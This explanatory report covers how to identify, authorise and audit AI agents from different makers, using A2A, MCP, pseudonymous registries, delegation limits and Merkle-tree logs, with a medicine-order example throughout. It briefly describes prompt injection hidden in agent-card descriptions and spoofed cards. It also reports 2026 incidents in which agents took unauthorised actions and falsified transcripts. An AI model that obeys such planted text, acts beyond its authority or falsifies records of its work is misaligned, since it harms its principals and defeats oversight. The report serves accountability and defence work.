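# Verifying behaviour and assigning accountability among AI agents from different makers

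## What a shared agent protocol does and who takes part

An agent protocol is an agreed set of message formats and rules that AI agents use to find, address and instruct one another. An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it plan, use tools and act over several steps. Companies, public bodies and private individuals now run agents on models from many different developers, and when two such agents interact, neither operator controls both. A shared protocol still lets the agents exchange messages, but it is much less help when something goes wrong and an outsider has to establish what an agent did and who should be held responsible.

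### The parts of an agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is software that runs a loop. The model produces a plan and then an instruction to act. The harness carries out that instruction, for example by querying a database, and returns the result to the model. The loop repeats until the task ends. A harness may also pause at set points for a person's approval. The scaffold is additional software that supplies tools, files and memory. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean only that it produces outputs people would associate with planning if a person produced them.

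These parts can have different owners. A company may write its own harness and scaffold around a model it rents from a developer, and a change to any of them can change what the agent does. For example, a model that drafts purchase orders for a clerk to approve poses a different kind of risk if it is given a payment tool and the approval step is removed. Naming the model therefore identifies only part of the agent. Operators can also start many instances from one specification, and each instance has its own context and behaves as a separate agent.

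### Two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which came from the AI company Anthropic, connects an agent to tools and data. Its November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) distinguishes a host (the application that contains the language model), a client (a connector inside that application) and a server (a service that offers context or capabilities). A server can offer resources (data for the user or the model), prompts (templates for messages and workflows) and tools (functions the model can execute). For example, a hospital could put its stock database behind an MCP server with a tool that looks up a product code. The November 2025 version keeps a stateful connection between client and server, whereas the later draft makes every request self-contained.

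Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to one another. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), reports that version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026 and that the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation in August, with support from more than 150 organisations. Organisations that support A2A don't necessarily use it. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes A2A from MCP, which covers how an agent connects to a system. One agent often uses both, accepting a task over A2A and then calling MCP servers to do the work.

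A2A is designed around opaque agents. As Ghumare explains, the client cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It receives only a description, a task identifier and the states the task passes through. This opacity makes commercial sense, since few firms would join a network that exposed their pricing logic to every customer, but it also means that a client has to take a great deal on trust.

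### From agent card to result

An exchange usually begins when the client fetches an agent card, a file that the remote agent's operator publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. The card lists what the agent offers, which address and message format to use, and what credentials the client must present. The client obtains those credentials outside the protocol and then sends a message.

The A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* gives an example in which a client asks a remote agent to book a flight. The remote agent creates a task with a unique identifier and returns it marked as needing input, with a question about the route. The client replies with San Francisco and New York and includes the same task identifier. A task like this can then enter a working state and end as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. If the remote agent lacks permission for a step, it can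 request authorisation by changing the task's state, and a client working for somebody else can pass that request on to them. The remote agent attaches its output to the task as an artifact, such as a document or a block of structured data.

The party that the card describes supplies everything in it. The A2A Protocol specification defines the card as a "self-describing manifest". A valid card must contain a name, a description, a version number and a list of skills, among other things, but the provider's name and a signature are optional. The card has no field for the underlying model. An operator could therefore publish a valid card that advertises expertise in buying medicines without naming a company or indicating what is running at the address.

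A signature gives an agent card limited protection. The publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, so that the same content always yields the same bytes, and then signs it with a private key. A client with the matching public key can detect any later change. Ghumare calls an unsigned agent card "a suggestion" in the second part of the guide, which cites two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address. In the other, the descriptions inside a card contain hidden instructions aimed at the model that reads them. A signature exposes the copied card if the client knows whose key to expect, but it doesn't prevent the second attack if the attacker signs their own card. Clients should also check the server's TLS certificate, the standard web mechanism that ties a connection to a domain name. Neither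 check tests whether the agent has the skills its card claims, and the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

The result needs the same caution as the card, because a task counts as "completed" when the remote agent reports it as completed. The specification lets the agent that did the work choose which messages to keep in the task history, so the history may be incomplete. The specification's list of artifact fields does not include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the content that would reveal later tampering. Dave and colleagues describe A2A artifacts as bound to such a hash, but an implementer would have to add it. Tracing work across both protocols is harder still, because one request may arrive over A2A and set off several MCP calls. Ghumare reports that builders complain about having to instrument each layer separately.

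In October 2025, *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues) argued that current standards lacked adequate rules on delegation, consent and authentication. Version 1.0 of A2A, released five months later, partly addressed this with exact rules for signing cards and a procedure for requesting authorisation during a task. It still relies on the underlying web security for identity.

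### Who takes part

An operator that builds on a closed model uses it through a service, because the weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) stay with the developer. The operator can show an outsider its contract with the developer, its own harness, and logs of what it sent and received, but not the model itself. The developer may be able to confirm which version handled a given request. Without help from the operator or the developer, an outsider can see only the agent's address and the text it sends.

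Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so an outsider can examine the published file in as much detail as they like. But the copy on an operator's machine may differ from that file. The operator may have trained the model further on its own data, removed its tendency to refuse certain requests, or replaced it with a different model. The original developer normally keeps no log of what the operator's copy does and may not know that it exists.

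Government systems, meaning agents run by or for a state body, can fall on either side of that division, since a ministry can rent a closed model or run an open one. They differ from other systems mainly in what the law requires of them. A public body can usually point to a legal mandate and a responsible office, which is more than many private operators offer, but it is often not allowed to disclose the material its agent worked from. Dave and colleagues, who work at two US national laboratories, designed a protocol to address this difficulty. Under their proposal, agents of the US nuclear regulator would exchange questions and answers with agents of companies that want to license a reactor. The companies would keep their trade secrets private and the regulator its internal deliberations. Only signed disclosures would enter a shared docket, which the parties could add to but not delete from.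 The team calibrated the design on 1,236 regulatory documents and built a working pilot. But every federal deployment they cite stays within a single agency, so by their account, such exchanges between a state's agents and outsiders' agents were still a proposal.

### Four questions

A dispute about an agent's conduct raises four questions. The first is who is acting, meaning which person or organisation is behind the agent at this address. The second is what is running there, including the model, any alterations to it and the harness it runs in. The third is what was done, including the messages, tool calls and approvals, and their order. The fourth is who is accountable for it and must explain what happened, repair the damage or pay for it.

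People tend to confuse these questions and can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the rest. Verifying a company's name does not show which model the company installed last night. A complete log may prove that an agent ordered the wrong item without showing whether the instruction, the model or the product list was at fault. Liability can even be assigned in advance, since an insurer may agree to pay for a loss before anyone knows how it will arise. Reid and colleagues add that some failures have no single origin, because the behaviour emerges only when agents interact. Since dismissal and legal liability do not deter an agent, they want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent.

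### Three tiers of governance

How hard these questions are depends on what rules the parties already share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance common to any two interacting agents. Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can inspect or stop any of them, so trust rests on where the agents came from. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they agree among themselves or which a mediating party such as a marketplace sets. Each organisation still governs its own agents but cannot inspect or stop the others'. In open environments, no authority covers everyone. Parties distrust each other by default and have to verify or contain any agent they meet, although voluntary standards can give them some shared rules.

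An organisation enters a tier by choosing where to deploy its agent, and it can do so without noticing. For example, a firm that builds a service agent for human customers may think of it as an internal system. Once a customer sends their own agent, the firm is dealing with an agent it does not govern.

Such dealings were uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of insurers, banks, marketplaces and start-ups, and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another deliberately, and that public-facing agents mostly had narrow jobs such as processing documents or answering queries. There is therefore little commercial experience of disputes between agents. Any accountability scheme also has to deal with cases in which a human principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) breaks the agreed rules, but Reid and colleagues exclude these from their analysis.

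### The medicine order

Suppose that a health ministry's agent needs 10,000 packs of hydralazine, a medicine for high blood pressure. It sends the order over A2A to a contracted distributor's agent, which runs on a closed model. The distributor is out of stock, so its agent delegates the order to a supplier's agent, which runs on an open-weight model that the supplier has altered. The supplier's agent reports its task as completed, the distributor's agent reports the same to the ministry, and two weeks later the clinics unpack hydroxyzine, an antihistamine with a similar name. Mistakes of this kind are fairly common. Reid and colleagues cite an empirical study in which miscoordination between agents caused about one in three failures of multi-agent systems.

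The ministry has the distributor's card, a task identifier, whatever messages its own system saved and an artifact that confirms the order. It has no card from the supplier and may not know that a supplier took part. The distributor and supplier share a second task with its own identifier, and the protocol does not require anyone to link the two tasks. The drug's name could have changed in the ministry's own message, in the distributor's rewording of it or in the output of the supplier's altered model. The name could also have stayed correct throughout, and someone in a warehouse could have picked up the wrong box. The contract sets some common rules for the ministry and the distributor, but the ministry has no agreement with the supplier.

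Four approaches address different parts of this gap. Identity schemes give each agent an identifier (agent ID) and link it to a person or organisation that must respond when something goes wrong. Shared records keep a signed account of each step, which outsiders can check and no party can secretly change. Checks on the running model rely largely on attestation, which is signed evidence, usually rooted in hardware, of what software a machine is running. Financial security requires someone to put up a deposit or buy insurance before an agent acts, so that there is money to pay for any harm.

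## Tying every agent to a responsible person

A court can order a person or company to pay damages, and a regulator can fine them or withdraw their licence, but neither can do this to software. A clinic that receives the wrong medicine therefore has no remedy until it can connect the agent that took the order to a person or company. This is the main reason to start with identity. The other approaches also depend on identity, because even a flawless record of what an anonymous agent did leaves the clinic with nobody to sue, and an insurer has to know whose conduct it is covering.

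Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) make this argument in an article based on a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators. Their example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That attack was eventually traced to OpenAI, but they expect other attackers to be harder to find. A malicious operator could deliberately stay anonymous, and an agent with no human principal might run itself on servers that nobody monitors closely.

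Outsiders may also wait a long time to hear from a developer that does disclose an incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, reports that between July and October 2026 four AI developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and OpenAI reportedly took 84 days to notify Australia of one breach. Mitiga, as a security vendor, has an interest in alarming figures, but the delay illustrates how much an injured party can depend on the developer to disclose an incident.

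### Identity binding, certification and agent IDs

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides attribution into identity binding, certification and agent IDs. Hadfield is also a senior author of this paper, so the two proposals are not independent.

Identity binding means authenticating a legal identity, such as a company's, and then linking it to an agent or to the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues compare this to a licence plate, which connects a car to a driver through a registry. The link can stay private. For example, a trusted intermediary might release the name only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. Binding doesn't settle who is to blame. If the distributor's agent orders the wrong drug, the employee who started it, the manager who reviewed its work and the company that employs them both could each bear some responsibility.

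Binding also makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who generated synthetic music, streamed it from fake accounts and took millions of dollars from Spotify. Similarly, one operator could send a marketplace thousands of agents that appear to be independent buyers. A bound identity can also provide evidence that an agent made a contract on behalf of a particular principal, which the distributor would need if the ministry disowned its order.

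Certification covers claims about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, how it handles sensitive information and what it can do after its operator modifies it. A user, a deployer or an outside auditor might make these claims. The counterparty has to check that a claim is true and that it applies to the agent in the interaction. Chan and colleagues would limit certificates to what current science can establish, which probably excludes a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

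The history of web certification is discouraging. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks, and a study that Chan and colleagues cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This is plausibly because a dubious site gains more from a badge than a trusted site does. A supplier of doubtful medicines would have the same incentive to seek one.

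An agent ID identifies a single instance of an agent, much as an operating system gives each running program a number. It can also carry the certificates and the bound identity. If an agent splits a harmful task among several sub-agents, their IDs can link them to the agent that created them. Existing identifiers link activity poorly. An OAuth token, which lets software act within a user's account, works with one service and cannot connect an agent's activity there with its activity elsewhere. An IP address may change, and several users may share one.

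### A registry of pseudonyms

Hadfield and colleagues combine these functions in one design. Before any transaction, the agent registers with a third-party registry, which ties the agent to its principal. The registry issues a pairwise pseudonymous identifier (PPID), which lets others confirm that a legal person is responsible for the agent without learning who that person is. In identity systems, "pairwise" normally means each counterparty receives a different identifier, so two hospitals that dealt with the same buyer could not match their records by comparing identifiers.

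The registry also holds an agent profile. Its standard contents would include a bill of materials (the underlying models, their evaluations and the agent's provider), the principal's identity, and the scope of the agent's authority and who granted it. Other fields could depend on the industry or describe the agent's goals. The profile would supply information that the A2A agent card leaves out, including the model's name. But the agent's own side registers the profile, so an entry is only as reliable as the checks a registry or auditor carries out.

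When two agents meet, each side can choose to ignore the other's identity, confirm only that a PPID exists, or query particular fields of the profile if the other agent permits it. A hospital buying printer paper might ask for nothing, whereas a ministry placing a large order for medicines might check that the distributor's agent has authority to accept it. Hadfield and colleagues would set stricter requirements for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials. Similarly, people already need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

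A neutral third party could hold sensitive information in escrow, including the link between a PPID and its principal. If the agent causes harm, the injured party goes through due process of law, and the escrow holder then discloses some or all of that information. In the medicine order, the ministry already knows the distributor. It would need the distributor's records to find the PPID of the supplier's agent, and could then seek the principal's name. This works only if the distributor asked for a PPID and kept it, and the design makes that check optional.

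Hadfield and colleagues think that industry could start with existing standards, without new legislation or a new government body. That seems realistic for issuing identifiers. Disclosing names is harder, because due process requires a court or another authority that the escrow holder will obey, and the ministry, the supplier and the registry may all be in different countries. In 2025, Chan and colleagues listed who may request a name, and under what conditions, as an open research question, and the registry proposal does not answer it.

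### Why agents are harder to identify than people

A passport works because its holder has one body that persists from one border to the next and that nobody can duplicate. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that agents have no equivalent, because an operator can copy an agent's model, configuration and credentials, and the copies are cryptographically identical. They conclude that nobody can enforce an instance's uniqueness without tying it to particular hardware.

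Hadfield and colleagues distinguish between cloning an agent into identical copies, forking it into separate versions, and merging it with other agents. Suppose the supplier registers one sales agent and clones it 200 times. If the clones share an identifier, the ministry cannot tell which one handled its order. If each has its own, the registry has to process 200 registrations, some for agents that exist for only a few seconds. An engineer then forks one clone and instructs the fork to accept substitute products. The fork still holds the original's credentials, but the registered profile no longer describes it. If the supplier later merges the fork with an agent that works for another client, the merged agent has two histories and perhaps conflicting permissions.

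Hadfield and colleagues want a protocol that tracks an agent's genealogy and authorisations and works equally well whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They do not specify how to build one.

One difficulty is deciding what an identifier should refer to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the agent (a configuration of instructions, tools and credentials), the workload (one running process) and any authority that a principal has delegated. Workload identity is the most mature. In the SPIFFE framework, software on the host machine checks a process before issuing it a short-lived certificate, for example by checking its user account and the fingerprint of the software image that started it. The payments company Block already uses SPIFFE in production, and the method can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies. However, the certificate covers only the process and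 gives no assurance about the model inside it or what the agent will do next.

Standards writers have not settled whether an OAuth client identifier refers to a piece of software or one running instance of it. Participants were still discussing this at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*).

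### Narrowing authority at each delegation

Even if the ministry knew the principal behind every agent in its order, it would not know what each agent had permission to do. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual's draft addressed to an IETF working group, sets out what a solution would require. The IETF has not adopted it as a standard. The draft's central rule is that each delegation may narrow authority but never widen it.

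Suppose the ministry allows its agent to spend up to $50,000 on medicines this month. For this order, the agent authorises the distributor's agent to commit up to $40,000, for hydralazine only, with delivery to the central depot. The distributor's agent then authorises the supplier's agent to commit up to $35,000, for the same product and depot. If A₀, A₁ and A₂ are the sets of actions that the three agents may take for the ministry, the rule requires A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂. The supplier's agent cannot add another drug or approve a $45,000 charge, although the ministry's agent could have approved that charge.

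Somebody outside the chain has to be able to check this. If the supplier's agent sends the order to an independent warehouse, the warehouse should be able to confirm from the credentials it receives that each limit fits inside the one before it and that the ministry is still the principal. If the authority includes the product code, an instruction to ship hydroxyzine falls outside that authority and the warehouse's system can refuse it. The check would not catch an error in the ministry's original order or a mistake on the warehouse floor.

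Current access tokens do not let the warehouse do this. An OAuth token typically carries a fixed list of permissions, called scopes, which the issuing server sets when it creates the token. The server may have a policy against granting a later agent more than an earlier one, but an outsider has to take the policy on trust. An extension called token exchange can record that one party acts on behalf of another. Reece objects that it does not let an arbitrary outsider verify that every step narrowed the authority, or that nobody changed the principal along the way. Otsuka and colleagues add that organisations have no shared vocabulary for scopes. If the distributor's token permits "cardiac stock" and the supplier's permits "generic purchasing", software cannot tell whether one includes the other.

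The warehouse may also never have dealt with the ministry's token server, because the two belong to different organisations. It could contact that server for every order, but this would slow the transaction and make it fail whenever the server was unavailable. It would also reveal to the ministry where and when its agents' authority was in use. Reece therefore wants the warehouse to decide from the credentials and locally stored data.

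That makes cancellation harder. If the ministry withdraws its authority at noon and the warehouse last updated its list of cancelled credentials at nine, the warehouse may still ship the order. Reece proposes setting a maximum age for the list and refusing the request if the list is older. The parties also need some way to establish at first contact that a cryptographic key really belongs to the health ministry. No protocol can remove that step, but they need to take it only once if the ministry then uses a chain of signatures to vouch for each new key.

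Reece lists ten requirements. One is that a system should check the principal's rights as well as the agent's. For example, the distributor's agent may have general permission to release stock, but it should not release the ministry's stock to a private clinic. Security engineers call an agent tricked in this way a "confused deputy". Giving the agent all of its principal's permissions would not solve this, because anyone who compromised the agent would gain them too. Another requirement is that if an action needs a person's approval, that need must remain through every delegation, and the approval must apply to one exact action and work only once. According to Reece, no widely deployed mechanism lets an outsider verify a chain of delegations locally while also supporting cancellation and audit across organisations.

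### What NIST and Singapore ask for

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether that identity should last beyond a single task, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). It proposed linking agents to particular users so that people remain accountable for what the agents do. Its first effort covers only agents inside enterprises. It excludes external agents from untrusted sources, which from the ministry's point of view include the supplier's agent.

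NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August, argues that agents should have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them. NIST objects to the common practice of giving an agent a person's password, because it becomes unclear whether the person or the agent acted. It also wants credentials to be short-lived and narrow in scope. But according to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys (secret strings that give access to a service).

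NIST followed this in October with ten principles, which Booth and colleagues from NIST and the research organisation MITRE published in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should be distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still listed it as soliciting comments in November (*Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). The centre plans to produce a practice guide that organisations may choose to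 use.

Otsuka and colleagues summarise two relevant documents from Singapore. The Infocomm Media Development Authority's framework for agentic AI, from January 2026, offers general principles, including accountability and human oversight. The Cyber Security Agency's addendum on securing agentic AI, issued in October 2025, contains more specific identity requirements and lists identity spoofing as a threat. Under it, organisations should keep a registry of trusted agents, authenticate agents with verifiable credentials and short-lived tokens, and prevent agents from passing their privileges to other agents without explicit authorisation.

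An organisation's own registry is much narrower than the shared one Hadfield and colleagues propose. The ministry's list would include its own agents and perhaps the distributor's, but not a supplier the ministry had never heard of. A discussion paper published alongside the addendum treats agent identity and delegation as unresolved and calls for research into standard protocols.

### Objections and replies

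A system that can trace agents can also trace the people who use them. Flanagan, who works on digital identity standards, imagines someone asking an agent to find a cheap flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. This request reveals much more than a list of the airline websites they visited would. She worries that identifiers meant to establish trust could let different services connect one person's activities. Chan and colleagues add that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowing, and that attackers could use leaked logs to identify agents worth targeting.

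Pairwise identifiers, escrow and limited queries address part of this concern. Flanagan notes that a service can often establish an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. Otsuka and colleagues describe how an agent can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the data behind it. These measures deal better with tracking between services than with the concentration of data in the registry. If a registry answers a query for every transaction, its operator learns who deals with whom. Reece wants to avoid the same exposure by keeping the token issuer out of each decision. A profile field describing the agent's intent would add the kind of detail that concerns Flanagan most. A registry could reduce the risk by issuing signed credentials for agents to carry and by collecting intent only where a transaction requires it.

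Agents can also be tied to a responsible person without a central registry. In *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent's controller creates a pair of cryptographic keys and registers an identifier on a blockchain, and an issuer signs credentials about the agent. To check them, a counterparty sends a fresh random number, which the agent signs together with the credential to show that it is not replaying an old message. In tests on an Ethereum test network, delays stayed within seconds and blockchain fees below one US dollar. But the security model assumes that controllers and issuers set up identities and issue credentials correctly. A self-created identifier also doesn't name anybody, so tracing it to a legal person requires an issuer to verify that person and keep the name. The sensitive data would therefore still exist, though spread among issuers.

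Credential theft is a more immediate problem. NIST warns that API keys and many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and that organisations often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. Under a registry, a thief could cause harm that investigators would trace to an innocent principal. The technical remedy is proof of possession, which requires the agent to sign each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. But an intruder who controls the agent's machine may still be able to make the agent sign requests. A fair system would therefore treat a registered identity as the starting point for an investigation, and let the principal report the theft and contest the attribution.

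Criminals have no reason to register their agents, and an agent that has escaped its operator's control is unlikely to present an identifier. Registration alone would probably have done little to prevent the incidents of 2026, in which agents did things their developers had not authorised. Supporters of a registry expect it to work mainly by denying access to unregistered agents. A bank or a DNA synthesis laboratory, for example, could refuse any agent without an identifier.

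Refusing agents that lack an ID works best for services that deal only with agents. Chan and colleagues note that a service that also accepts ordinary software would struggle to require an agent ID, because ordinary software has none, and that the puzzles websites use to detect automated visitors are unreliable. An agent with its user's password may look exactly like the user. Hadfield and colleagues also concede that agents shut out of ordinary finance might turn to cryptocurrencies, which have no built-in identity checks. Refusal is therefore most practical for a limited number of high-stakes services, and it will be hardest to enforce against altered copies of open-weight models.

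Finally, an agent with a verified identity can still behave badly. Xu and colleagues cite an analysis by the security company Trustwave in which a malicious agent could pass every identity check in A2A and still attract tasks by exaggerating its abilities on its card. Reece explicitly leaves out the misuse of authority that an agent legitimately holds, for instance when hidden instructions mislead it. Asking a person to approve every step is a weak safeguard because, as NIST warns, people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them.

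Linking an agent to an identified principal gives that principal a reason to supervise it, because an injured party can find them afterwards. That reason is strong for an established distributor with contracts to lose, but much weaker for a supplier that registers a company with no assets and abandons it after the first complaint.

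## Keeping records that outsiders can check

Once the ministry knows which companies ran the agents that handled its order, it can complain to each company. The distributor may reply that it asked for hydralazine, and the supplier may reply that it shipped what the distributor asked for. Both can produce their own logs, but the ministry cannot tell whether either company edited its log after the clinics complained.

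To settle the matter, an investigator needs a chain of records that runs from what the user wanted, through every delegation and permission, to the act that caused the harm. Ordinary logs rarely provide this. A payment system may record that a payment went out but not who wanted or approved it. In the medicine order, the chain also crosses at least three organisations, none of which can read the others' systems. But the records cover messages and actions rather than models, so an investigator can follow them in the same way whether an agent runs on a closed model, an altered open-weight model or a ministry's own system.

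### Who writes which record

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a design for such a chain. Its authors work at Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, and the paper is an individual Internet-Draft from September that the IETF has not adopted. In one example, a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the traveller gets a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Without linked records, the traveller cannot tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

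Under the proposal, every participant records its own part, so nobody has to trust one central observer. The user's system writes interaction records of prompts, approvals and refusals. An agent writes a delegation record when it passes authority to another agent, and an action record when it calls a tool or service. The tool or service separately records the request as it arrived, whatever the agent later reports.

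Authorisation transition records cover changes in permission, such as an approval, an expiry or a cancellation. If the ministry withdraws its authority at noon and the warehouse ships the order at one o'clock, these records show an auditor that the authority had already lapsed. The auditor can replay the changes to work out what each agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Two identifiers link the records. Every record that results from one request carries the same trace identifier, which the agents pass along with their messages. Each record also carries a parent identifier, which points to the record that led to it. A minimal set for the medicine order might look like this:

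| Record | Written by | Type | Parent | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Ministry's ordering system | Interaction | None | An officer approves 10,000 packs of hydralazine |
| R2 | Ministry's agent | Delegation | R1 | The distributor's agent may spend up to $40,000 on hydralazine |
| R3 | Distributor's agent | Delegation | R2 | The supplier's agent may spend up to $35,000 on hydralazine |
| R4 | Warehouse's stock system | Action | R3 | A request arrives for 10,000 packs of hydroxyzine, and the system releases them |

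An auditor collects the records and decides, without having to trust the agents, whether their behaviour matched the user's intent and the authority in force at the time. The design works only after the fact, and Kühlewind and Birkholz leave it to others to use the same records to stop an agent while it is acting.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also make two kinds of supporting evidence optional. Attestation supports a claim about where a record came from, and can range from the writer's own signature to hardware evidence of which software produced the record. Transparency logging places the record in an append-only log, where later changes are detectable. The choice depends on how strong a system's auditors need the evidence to be. For consequential actions, however, which would presumably include an order for 10,000 packs of medicine, Kühlewind and Birkholz expect both. They also expect the record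 to be registered in the log before it leaves the systems that produced it, or as soon as a network connection allows.

### Signatures, hash chains and Merkle trees

These techniques all rely on a cryptographic hash function, written H here, which computes a fingerprint of a record. With SHA-256, a common choice, the fingerprint of any record is 32 bytes long. Changing a single letter of the record produces an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same fingerprint.

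The distributor signs R3 by applying its private key to the record's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect a later change, as with a signed agent card. But the distributor could still delete R3 after the clinics complain, or sign a different version and give it an earlier date.

A hash chain makes this harder by including each fingerprint in the next one. If ∥ means "joined to", then:

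h₁ = H(R1), h₂ = H(h₁ ∥ R2), h₃ = H(h₂ ∥ R3), h₄ = H(h₃ ∥ R4)

If somebody alters R2, then h₂, h₃ and h₄ all change, and anyone who saved the original h₄ will notice the difference. But to confirm that R2 belongs to the chain, a verifier needs h₁ and every record from R2 onwards. In a chain of a million records, checking an early one could take almost a million steps and would expose everybody else's records along the way.

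A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining the fingerprints in pairs. With four records, the log's operator computes:

- L₁ = H(R1), L₂ = H(R2), L₃ = H(R3), L₄ = H(R4)
- A = H(L₁ ∥ L₂), B = H(L₃ ∥ L₄)
- root = H(A ∥ B)

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that R3 is in the log, the distributor supplies R3 and two fingerprints, L₄ and A. The verifier hashes R3 to get L₃, combines it with L₄ to get B, combines A with B, and compares the result with the published root. The verifier never sees the other three records.

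Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, proving that a record is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) tested a Merkle log for agent actions and measured a proof of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, at 10,000 entries.

The same structure can prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the ministry saved the root, A, when the log contained just R1 and R2. After R3 and R4 arrive, the operator sends the ministry B, and the ministry checks that H(A ∥ B) equals the new root. If the operator had changed or removed either early record, the check would fail. Web browsers already depend on logs of this kind through a system called Certificate Transparency, which uses them to record billions of the certificates that identify websites.

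A service that runs such a log for signed statements is called a transparency service. The IETF's *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, compares registering a statement to notarising it. The service checks that the statement meets its policy, adds it to the ledger and issues a receipt. Microsoft's ledger for signed software uses the standard's receipt format. The standard was written for supply chains, but Kühlewind and Birkholz want to reuse it for agents' records.

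A dishonest operator could still keep two versions of the log and show the ministry one and the supplier the other. Each version would pass every check when examined alone. The ministry and the supplier would discover the deception only by comparing roots, so Kühlewind and Birkholz advise anyone worried about this to register records with several services and check that they agree.

### What a registered record proves

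If the distributor registers R3 at 10:05, an auditor can later establish that it was signed with the distributor's key, that it entered the log before R4, and that nobody has changed it since. But the order of registration may differ from the order of events. The distributor's agent might have delegated the task at 9:50, and the time in the record is only the distributor's claim.

A record can pass these checks and still be false. For example, the distributor's agent could ask the supplier for hydroxyzine but register a record of a request for hydralazine. The signature would be valid and the Merkle proof would succeed. Agents may also give false accounts of their own work, as the falsified transcripts in the Hugging Face incident showed.

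The tree also doesn't show whether the records are complete, since a record that nobody submits leaves no gap. Parent identifiers help a little, because if R4 names R3 as its parent and nobody can produce R3, the auditor knows that a record is missing. But if the distributor and supplier make a second arrangement by email, no record will refer to it.

*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026) notes that claims about a user's authority, an agent's identity and its actions need different verifiers and go out of date at different rates. A protocol that combines these claims in one audit record can imply more authority or accountability than anyone has established. R3, for example, contains the distributor's statement that the ministry authorised it to buy hydralazine. An auditor would need R2 to confirm this, because the distributor's signature on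 R3 is not evidence that the ministry gave its authorisation.

### Who should make the record

The easiest arrangement is for each agent to record its own actions, but its operator then controls both the agent's conduct and the record of it. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that such records are useful for monitoring but don't allow a third party to hold the operator to account.

In Zhang's prototype, PunkGo, a separate program on the same machine commits each of the agent's actions to a Merkle tree, so the agent cannot alter earlier entries. The median delay is less than 1.3 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But Zhang acknowledges that someone with full administrative control of the computer could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. The rebuilt log would be consistent. This may not matter to someone tracking an agent on their own laptop, the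 use Zhang has in mind, but it matters a great deal to the ministry, because the supplier controls the machine that keeps the log. If the supplier had to send each new root to an outsider as the log grew, a rebuilt tree would not match the roots already sent.

Records made by the counterparty are more informative because the two sides usually have opposing interests. If the distributor's record of what it sent matches the supplier's record of what it received, neither can easily claim later that the message was different. If the records conflict, the auditor knows which messages to investigate. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a version that needs no third party, in which each agent sends its records to the agent it is dealing with, over the connection they already use. But companies that trade together may have reasons to protect each other. A small supplier that depends on one distributor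 might sign whatever account the distributor prefers.

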